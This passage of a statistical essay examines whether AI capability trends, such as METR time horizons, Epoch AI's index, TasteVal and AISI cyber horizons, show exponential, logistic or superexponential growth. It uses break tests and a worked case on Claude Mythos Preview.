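They chose parameters to minimise the average squared error in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential by minimising the error in logarithms. In minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes counts ten times as much as a miss by a factor of two on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. The early models show whether growth was exponential over a long period, but they hardly affect this fit. It depends mainly on the five models from 2025, and five points are few for three parameters.

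When error was measured in minutes, the logistic curve fitted much better than METR's exponential. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340, which means typical misses of about 5 minutes rather than 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, since only their curve had been chosen to minimise this kind of error. They had also measured the error on the same models they used for the fit, because there were too few to set any aside. They wrote that they were not aiming for a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They were less cautious in the abstract, where they stated that the data did not support exponential growth, and in the title of a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

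The curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's scores around that point were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, which suggests a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours. METR had already published a higher score, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added to its tracker on 19 December 2025, but that model is not among the 15. Including it would not have settled whether the curve has that ceiling, because the model's 95% interval began at 110 minutes.

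Metavert lists METR's scores for five later models:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon in hours | 95% interval in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3 to 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9 to 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1 to 12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5 to 55.1 |

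All five are above 3.3 hours, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's score by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5.2 hours. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are slightly above that, by much less than their margins of error. Opus 4.6 is more than twice as high, although the lower end of its interval is almost exactly at the adjusted ceiling. Mythos Preview is the clearest evidence against the curve. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, but even the lower end of the model's interval is well above 5.2 hours.

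Scott Alexander mocked the paper in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). He ranked it first in a list of forecasts that wrongly predicted a trend would flatten, ahead of forecasts of solar power and United Nations projections of falling birth rates. He argues that every exponential must level off eventually, but that this is no reason to expect it to happen around the time of the analysis. In his view, anyone who predicts a plateau should explain what will cause it or fall back on a general rule for how long trends last, which a later section discusses.

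He is right about this curve, but a list of failed plateau forecasts can't show how often such forecasts fail. Airspeed records, his own example, did flatten. Several generations of engines each improved and then reached their limits, and the record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since the last of them.

The failure of one logistic curve also doesn't establish the exponential it was meant to replace. With METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, GPT-5's 214 minutes would grow to 6.8 hours by the release of Opus 4.6, which is well below 12 hours too. The failure doesn't rule out a higher ceiling either, since a curve that levels off at 100 hours could fit all of the scores above.

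Ge and colleagues had a second model, which these scores do not test. It treats a system's ability as the product of two parts, the base model and its training in reasoning, each with its own logistic curve:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here h is the time horizon and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. On this view, each technology improves quickly after its introduction and then levels off, so a series of new technologies can look like one long exponential until no more arrive. In the fit, the base part passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. All five models in the table came out before then.

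Using much the same data, the same researchers placed the main slowdown in June 2025 with one model and in June 2026 with another. The second model has a plausible mechanism, but its forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. Ge and colleagues accept that curve fitting cannot predict whether one will.

### Superexponential curves

Conversely, people may see a trend speed up and assume that it will keep speeding up. The best-known example is the forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

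One of their two methods extends METR's time horizons, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

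If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take:

T = D · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10 · D · (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n goes to zero and T approaches 10 · D. With D at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, near the end of 2028.

Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year, ten years is about 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. At a constant doubling time, this takes 73 months, until spring 2031. With shrinking doubling times it takes 37 months, until spring 2028. (This leaves out their allowances for cost, for unreleased models and for AI speeding up its own development.)

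The superexponential forecast depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each took 5% less, the same growth would take 51 months instead of 37. The starting point hardly matters. If the best model in March 2025 had managed only 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, the superexponential forecast would be less than four months later, while the exponential one would be more than two years later. Because making current models 60 times weaker barely changes the superexponential forecast, that forecast is mostly a consequence of the assumed shape of the curve.

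Early data can't show which curve is right. The first four doublings take 15.5 months on the superexponential curve, and a steady exponential would complete 3.4 doublings in the same time. The curves then differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is again within the error of one METR score. METR accepted that there is a good argument for growth eventually becoming superexponential, but warned that there is little data on the strength of the effect and that the forecast is highly sensitive to it.

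Lifland and Jurkovic gave an empirical and a conceptual reason for their choice. The empirical reason was that METR had found a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with seven months since 2019. They noted that this was based on few data points (six, according to *METR Time Horizons*). The conceptual reason was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after receiving feedback, and this method's median date moved from 2027 to 2029.

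The blogger titotal criticised the model's superexponential curve at length in 2025. The AI safety researcher Jacob Hilton made a shorter case against such curves in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, after the release of GPT-5 in August of that year. He argued that a superexponential fit to the existing measurements deserves no more than about 5% weight. He thinks growth may well become superexponential once AI speeds up AI research, but argues that the existing scores contain almost no information about when or how.

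He mainly argues that the recent acceleration had an ordinary and temporary cause. The newest models had been trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which improves with computing power and had started out using little of it. Developers could increase that computing power very quickly at first, but not once it made up a large share of their total costs. Another new method could cause another burst, but the shape of the current one doesn't show how often that will happen. He also gave a theoretical reason to expect an exponential trend. A system learning tasks that are twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice as much computation, and computation has been growing exponentially.

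His alternative is to fit an exponential, with wide error bars, to a period about as long as the forecast. A forecast one year ahead would use the last year of data, and one five years ahead would use the last five years.

One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied that he mostly agreed the data did not distinguish much between the two shapes, and that he relied on the conceptual argument instead. He suggested that someone who can make steady progress on a project for a million years needs hardly any new skill to continue for ten million. Hilton doubted this, because a longer project also involves combining a larger number of intricate parts.

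They also discussed whether an AI better than people at everything would have an infinite time horizon, which would require superexponential growth at some point. Hilton answered that no complex system is perfectly reliable. If a system succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks, it should succeed at fewer of the ten-million-year ones. Multiplying the probabilities, it would complete ten million-year tasks in a row 90% of the time, and its 50% horizon would be about 69 million years, which is still finite. The forecaster called this his main reason for doubting a curve that reaches infinity, though he still found it strange that an extremely capable AI would almost always fail at some length of task.

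By autumn 2026 Hilton was asking whether AI's progress in mathematics had proved him wrong. He quoted the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who had noticed that the problems models could solve took people about ten times longer each year: five seconds for school arithmetic, a minute for a harder benchmark, ten minutes for an olympiad qualifying exam and 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Brown guessed from this that in 2028 AI might solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems with a million-dollar prize. He said it happened much sooner.

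Hilton wrote that a confirmed break in this trend would be substantial evidence against his argument and might change how quickly he expected AI to overtake people in other fields. But he wanted a careful study first. The trend consists of four rough estimates, each from a different test, and the latest point is a problem that became known because an AI had solved it. A fair comparison would also include similar problems that AI had failed to solve, the computing power used on each, and the success rate. He noted that Epoch AI's capability index for mathematics had not accelerated over the same period. One commenter added that Brown's dates were too far apart. The commenter estimated that models passed about 83% on the second, third and fourth tests in September 2024, December 2024 and July 2025, which would mean the horizon had already been growing much faster than tenfold a year.

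## Testing whether a trend has changed

Hilton wanted a careful study before accepting that AI progress in mathematics had sped up. A study of that kind, for any capability, has five steps:

1. Choose the series and the scale before looking for a change: which models count, which date each one gets, and whether to use the score or its logarithm.
2. Fit one trend to the whole series.
3. Fit an alternative that allows a change, such as separate lines before and after a breakpoint.
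4. Work out whether the alternative fits better by more than its extra parameters would achieve on noise.
5. Repeat the comparison with other models, dates and curves.

The first step is to choose a scale, and that choice can decide the result. A time horizon that grows exponentially gets steeper when plotted in minutes, so a test that assumes a straight line will eventually detect a break even though the growth rate is constant. The examples below use the logarithm of the time horizon.

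### The Chow test on eight METR scores

The Chow test compares one line fitted to all the data with two separate lines, one fitted before a suspected change and one after. The table lists eight 50% time horizons, mostly from METR's January 2026 revision. The time horizon for o1 comes from the older set of tasks.

| Model | Release date | Horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 |
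| GPT-4, November version | 6 November 2023 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 5 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 |

Suppose that we had decided in advance to test for a break between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models having arrived between those dates. We fit three lines to the logarithms: one to all eight models, one to the first three and one to the last five. For each line we add up the squared misses, which gives the residual sum of squares (RSS). The test statistic, as set out in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026), is:

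F = ((RSS_all − RSS_1 − RSS_2) / k) / ((RSS_1 + RSS_2) / (n − 2k))

Here n is the number of models and k = 2 is the number of parameters in each line. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator is the noise that remains around the two lines.

The single line has a doubling time of 131 days and an RSS of 2.223. The two separate lines have a combined RSS of 0.142, so F is (2.081 / 2) / (0.142 / 4), or about 29. If the trend had not changed and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 6.9 5% of the time and reach 29 about 0.4% of the time.

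The test detects a change in level, slope or both, and the fitted lines show which changed. On o1's release date, the early line gives 5.5 minutes and the later one gives 42. The doubling time also drops from 859 days to 113. A fit that allows only a level shift, with the same slope on both sides, has an RSS of 1.33, which is better than one line but much worse than two lines with different slopes.

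However, the 859-day figure is unreliable because it is based on only three early models, all from one developer. The table also omits models that METR tested between GPT-4o and o1, such as o1-preview. Including them could make the change look more gradual.

### Why searching for the date raises the bar

Analysts usually don't know in advance when a trend might have changed, so they try every date that leaves enough models on both sides and keep the one with the largest F. With at least three models on each side, the METR series has three possible breakpoints, with F values of 29, 1.4 and 0.9.

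The largest F value from tests at several dates is more likely to be high by chance than the F value at a single date chosen beforehand. If ten tests were independent, at least one would cross the 5% threshold about 40% of the time even if the trend had not changed. Tests at neighbouring dates use much the same data, so the actual false positive rate is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The same problem arises when someone sees a kink on a chart and tests only that date, because they have already searched by eye.

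The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated thresholds for this "sup-F" test, where "sup" stands for supremum, roughly the maximum. For two parameters, a large sample and a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, the 5% threshold is about 5.9. For a single date fixed in advance it is 3.0. His calculation doesn't cover regressions on time itself, and a dozen models is not a large sample, so a bootstrap is safer here:

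1. Fit a single line and record each model's distance from it.
2. Create an artificial series by drawing from those distances at random, with repeats, and adding them to the line.
3. Search that series for its best breakpoint and record the largest F.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as high as the real one.

Because the METR example has only three candidate dates, a simpler correction is to multiply the p-value of 0.4% by three. This gives an upper limit of about 1.2%, so the search over dates doesn't explain the result.

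A search for a break in a trend always returns a best-fitting date, even if the trend never changed. *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026) tested for a change in how closely Irish data-centre electricity use follows GDP. The best-fitting date was the first quarter of 2021, the same quarter the study had set as the start of its "AI era". But the test statistic was only 2.68, far below the threshold for statistical significance, so the match in dates is no evidence of a break.

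A break test can give a significant result even when nothing sudden happened. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that if the true trend is a smooth curve that keeps getting steeper, such as a quadratic, the test will reject a single straight line almost every time once there are enough data. This happens because two lines approximate a curve better than one. Claiming a break therefore requires comparing it with smooth accelerating curves as well as with a straight line.

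### Comparing more than two curves

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can rank any number of curves on the same data. With normally distributed errors, it is, up to a constant:

BIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + k · ln(n)

A lower score is better. The first term gets smaller as the fit improves, and the second adds ln(n) for each parameter. k counts all the model's parameters, including the breakpoint if the analyst searched for it. Two separate lines with a searched breakpoint therefore have five parameters, while one line has two.

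With ten points, the three extra parameters add 3 · ln(10), or 6.9, to the BIC, so BIC favors two lines if they cut the RSS in half. At a date fixed in advance, noise alone would do this about one time in eight, and searching over dates would make it more common. A slightly better BIC with ten models is therefore weaker evidence than the usual 5% standard requires. BIC also measures only how well a curve fits the data it was fitted to.

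Expanding-window cross-validation tests how well each curve predicts the scores of later models. The analyst fits the curve to the earliest few models, predicts the rest, then adds the next model to the fit and repeats. This mimics forecasting and penalises curves that bend to fit noise. With ten models and a minimum of five for fitting, there are five rounds and 15 predictions, but they cover only five different models, so one odd score can affect all five rounds.

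The method is also slow to detect a recent break. If the trend changed after the seventh of ten models, the forecaster needs the eighth and ninth to estimate a new line, which leaves only the tenth to test it fairly.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applied this method to four measures: its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

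The eight curves included a single straight line, a quadratic, an exponential, a hyperbola and a line with at most one breakpoint, which BIC selected. Another, the "reasoning split", fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the capability index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so each curve had at least four or five points. Epoch AI chose prediction error over the next six months as its main criterion before comparing the curves.

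On the first three measures, separating reasoning models from the others gave the best predictions. Reasoning models showed both a level shift and a slope change: they started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

Several smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. To test the ranking, Epoch AI removed one AI model at a time and counted a curve among the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 models or fewer, a single trial meets that threshold, so runners-up qualify easily. Still, if removing one model can change which curve ranks first, the data are not enough to determine which curve is right, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not give a precise growth rate.

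The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for a break at the arrival of reasoning models. The split also benefits from hindsight, which cross-validation doesn't correct for. Epoch AI chose the two categories in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well, but a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to draw the line there. The categories don't isolate one cause either, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer over the same few months.

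On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that recent training had not focused on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real break. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning, so they may not represent other kinds of work.

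### A detector with many false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested a simpler method in December 2025. They fitted two connected trends to the frontier series of their capability index, estimated the breakpoint as part of the fit, and reported an acceleration if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor, such as two.

The method was first tested on simulated data, where the correct answer was known. One simulation had 600 models released between 2020 and 2030 and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a quarter of the benchmarks and the rate of progress doubling at the start of 2027. With moderate noise, the method detected such a doubling within two or three months if every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly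 little difference.

When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the series. These false positives make its quick detection of real accelerations much less impressive. Suppose that one in five periods contains a real acceleration and the method catches every one. Out of 100 periods, it would report 20 real accelerations and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of its reports would be correct. They called the method "fairly ad hoc" and recommended using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. Their example also had 60 models a year, far more than METR tests.

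On real data, the method placed a break in April 2024. The index rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of two. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024. Given the false-alarm rate, a ratio of 2.05 would have made little difference. METR's time horizons suggested a similar acceleration in 2024, which makes the result more convincing, although the two measures include many of the same models.

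Reasoning models could still be the cause, even though April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first one. Connected lines cannot jump, so they can match a sudden rise only by starting to climb before it happens. In the METR example, the two separate lines cross in November 2023, a year before o1, even though the large gap between them comes after GPT-4o. A fitted breakpoint can therefore be far from the date of the event that caused the change.

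### Two measures from the same runs

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a sup-F test with a bootstrap. Its benchmark measures how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models on eight tasks, with six runs per task. Each run could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts for comparison.

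Each run received two scores. The compute multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a given result. A model that needs 20 hours of computation to match what an expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares the quality of the final results, regardless of speed.

One analysis of 17 frontier models tried every breakpoint that left at least three models on each side, then repeated the search on 3,000 series resampled around a single line.

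| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Best breakpoint | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Bootstrap p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months, then 3.0 | 14.6 months throughout |

The second column shows how much searching for the break date matters. If Jaffe and Sherburn had fixed the date in advance, an F of 7.2 with 17 models would have given a p-value of 0.008, and they could have reported a break. After allowing for the search, the p-value is 0.12.

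The break in the compute multiplier is much better supported. The break remained when all models were compared directly with the experts, without older and newer models as intermediate reference points. When the tasks and runs were redrawn at random, at least 91% of the draws showed a break under every variation except leaving out the two newest models, which reduced the share to 82%.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. The break fell on 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, in only 48% of the draws, and on the release date of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. Letting the date vary also widens the 95% interval for the new doubling time from 2.3–4.8 to 1.7–5.0 months. The old doubling time is even less certain, at 6.6 to 54 months, so the exact ratio of 14 to 3 is unreliable.

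The compute and performance multipliers can differ because they put the same runs on different scales. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 19-fold, from 0.12 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier tripled, from 0.37 to 1.14. If the last hours of computation improve an experiment's result only slightly, a model with slightly better ideas can match the expert's final result in half the time. The compute multiplier is the one to use for estimating how much computation AI could save a laboratory, and the performance multiplier is for estimating how good its results will be.

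Jaffe and Sherburn state in their abstract that the performance multiplier shows no acceleration. A p-value of 0.12 supports only the weaker claim that they found no convincing break, especially as the multiplier's best breakpoint fell on the same day.

### How the starting date sets the rate

Many reports of acceleration compare growth rates over windows of different lengths without testing whether the trend has changed. METR's January 2026 revision gives growth rates for three such windows, on both its old and new sets of tasks. The last column uses the rates from the new set to project one year ahead from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes.

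| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

Changing only the starting date changes the one-year forecast almost fivefold. Switching to the new tasks also cut the doubling time for the window since 2023 by 34 days, mainly because scores for GPT-4 versions fell while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose. The 95% intervals for that window overlap considerably, at 129 to 211 days on the old tasks and 107 to 161 on the new ones. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so it was measuring a slightly different trend. METR reused the old scores for models from before 2023, so the 2019 figure didn't change.

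The shortest window does not always give the best estimate of the current rate. In the eight-model example, the doubling time is 131 days from GPT-4 onwards, 92 days from GPT-4o onwards and 113 days from o1 onwards. The middle window gives the shortest doubling time because it begins just before the large rise to o1, and the fit spreads that rise over the whole period as if it were steady growth. If the rise was a level shift, a forecaster who extends the 92-day rate assumes that similar shifts will continue.

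The choice of baseline period matters just as much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's November finding that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before. It also reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

### How steady progress can seem to accelerate

A frontier series contains only records, and records depend partly on how many models someone tests. Suppose random error gives the natural logarithm of each score a standard deviation of 0.35, so that 95% of scores fall within a factor of two of the truth. The best of ten equally capable models would then score about 40% higher, on average, than the best of two. An evaluator who went from testing two models a year to testing ten would see about half a doubling of progress that never happened. Epoch AI repeated its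 analysis on major numbered releases, whether or not they set a record, and its main conclusions held.

An ordinary fit gives each model equal weight, so when releases are unevenly spaced, a month with four releases counts four times as much as a month with one. Epoch AI dealt with this by interpolating a score for every day. That evens out the weights but adds no information, so treating 700 daily values as 700 independent observations would give p-values that are far too small.

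A combined series can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Todd (2026) gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. As a hypothetical illustration, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The same can happen to a capability frontier when a faster-improving developer takes the lead, which is a reason to fit each developer's trend separately as well.

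Errors that models share are harder to remove. The Chow test and the simple bootstrap above assume independent errors, but a set of tasks that happens to suit reasoning models would raise all their scores together, which would look just like a break. Adding more reasoning models would make this false break more statistically significant. Jaffe and Sherburn addressed this by resampling whole tasks and found that the choice of tasks caused most of the uncertainty. Resampling still cannot correct a bias shared by all eight tasks.

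Tests that are too easy for the newest models distort the end of the series, where a recent change would appear. On METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) writes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its limit. He concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact. The lengths of the hardest tasks are also uncertain. When METR revised its suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long, models that can solve those tasks score too high, and a steady trend appears to bend upwards.

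### When a test finds no break

The power of a test, meaning its chance of detecting a change that really happened, is low with short series. Suppose ten models appear at three-month intervals, their scores scatter by the same 0.35, and halfway through the series the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.5. A Chow test at the exact date of the change would detect it only about 25% of the time, or about 16% if only three of the ten models came out after the change. Searching for the date would lower both percentages.

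With half the scatter in the scores, the test would detect the midway change much more often, about 74% of the time. An evaluator who can't wait for more models can reduce the scatter by adding tasks and attempts, but only the part that comes from measurement.

A test that finds no break should come with an interval for the ratio of the new slope to the old one. Intervals of 0.9 to 1.2 and 0.5 to 4 both include 1, which means no change, but the first rules out a doubling of the rate, while the second allows anything from a halving to a quadrupling. The interval matters for WeirdML and TasteVal's performance multiplier, where the absence of a clear break is compatible with a sizeable acceleration.

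The same caution applies to evidence that progress is slower than the charts suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cited OpenAI's internal data, which showed that the length of real tasks its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is useful evidence that a trend on tidy, checkable tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. But four months is a very short period for estimating a growth rate, and slow growth on real tasks does not rule out a real acceleration on benchmarks, because the two series measure different things.

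## A worked case: was Claude Mythos Preview a step change?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Largely because of the model's hacking skills, the company gave access only to partners that maintain important software. Estimates of the advance varied widely. On Anthropic's own capability index, progress since Opus 4.6 seemed to be up to 4.3 times the previous rate, which would mean more than eight months of progress in two. *How good is Mythos?*, published in May, put the model only one or two months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's general index.

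These readings conflict less than they seem to, because one compares the model with Anthropic's earlier models and the other with every developer's. They also rely on different tests, so it makes sense to consider each measure separately and then check it against later models.

### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's capability index by adding its internal benchmarks. The resulting index, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few benchmarks and models appear in both datasets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. For the trend, Anthropic used only its own models, each in its best configuration, and dropped any model that did not set a record, which left few data points.

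It then fitted one line before a breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

The old slope is almost the same in both fits, so the ratios differ because of the later line. The only score after Opus 4.6 is Mythos Preview's, so the later slope behind the 4.3 ratio is one model's gain divided by a two-month gap. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, that slope would have been half as steep and the ratio about 2.1.

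Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. Few of its tests were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's score was also imprecise. Anthropic refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It did not report the result, which would have been useful because the similar method of Ho and colleagues produced many false alarms. Anthropic also said it did not know whether later models would continue the steeper slope.

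The distance from the old line is a more informative measure, and Anthropic reported it nine days later in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A line through eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above it. Dividing by the slope gives:

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead of the trend line. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, Mythos Preview represented about seven months of progress in two months, somewhat less than the highest ratio suggests.

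The slope of 13.6 is lower than the earlier 15.5 partly because the scale changed. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic first anchored the scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. Points from the two cards are therefore not interchangeable, but shifting or stretching the whole scale does not change a ratio of slopes or a lead in months.

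The lead depends on how the model is dated. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, and dating the model from then would add six weeks to the lead. But most models on such charts are dated from their public release, and Mythos Preview had no public release.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. The company was therefore judging its own model against a threshold it had set itself. It accepted that its progress had sped up but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the speedup.

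Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people behind the advances said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. This claim is also the hardest to check, because Anthropic kept the details secret and shared more of them only with outside reviewers.

Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed. Any help from AI would have come from earlier models, so the slope doesn't measure how much Mythos Preview could speed up research. This is correct, but it means that the effect of Mythos Preview on research will have to be judged from the next models.

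The third argument is about productivity. Technical staff gave a wide range of estimates of how productive Mythos Preview made them, with a geometric mean of about four times their productivity with no AI. Anthropic calculated that overall progress would still be less than twice as fast, because research also needs computation to test ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

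If progress grows as a power of researchers' output, with exponent e, then a 40-fold gain that doubles progress gives:

40^e = 2, so e = ln 2 / ln 40 = 0.19

A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. With an exponent of 0.5, it would double the rate of progress. The conclusion depends on Anthropic's internal estimate of the exponent and on employees' guesses about their own productivity.

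Finally, Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and in some cases the model had competently carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had checked only positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that everyone had overlooked.

These arguments are about what caused the step, not whether it happened. A five-month lead is the same size whether people or AI produced it. The cause does affect the forecast, because a one-off discovery suggests a level shift, while AI that speeds up its own development suggests a lasting change in slope.

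### The institute's cyber time horizons

AISI calculates 80% time horizons for cyber tasks. It timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI made this revision before anyone had tested Mythos Preview.

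Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends substantially. Because two developers did so within weeks, a lucky training run is a less likely explanation. But both models were scored on the same tests, so an error in those tests could have raised both scores.

AISI checked whether its trend depended on any one model by leaving each out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This supports the trend before Mythos Preview, but it can't show whether the two new models belong to a faster trend.

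The tests were also too short. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12, and AISI had few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, but this does not prove a horizon well beyond eight hours. A model that can solve 80% of all tasks of this length, and always fails at the rest, would solve all of a random set of six with probability 0.8^6, or 26%. Testers would need at least 14 such tasks to bring that probability below 5%.

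AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. This cap probably hides part of recent models' lead, because they benefit most from larger budgets. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI called the result a step change in passing, but left open whether it was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

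METR's time horizons for software tasks show much less of a break. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 if Mythos Preview is excluded, and every 4.0 months if it is included. METR's 50% horizons of 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 and 17.4 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview imply a doubling time of about 114 days over the two months between them, close to the earlier trend. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had predicted 40 hours from the model's AECI score. METR's wide interval includes both that forecast and a result well below trend, so this measurement doesn't rule out either one.

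### Exploits and vulnerabilities

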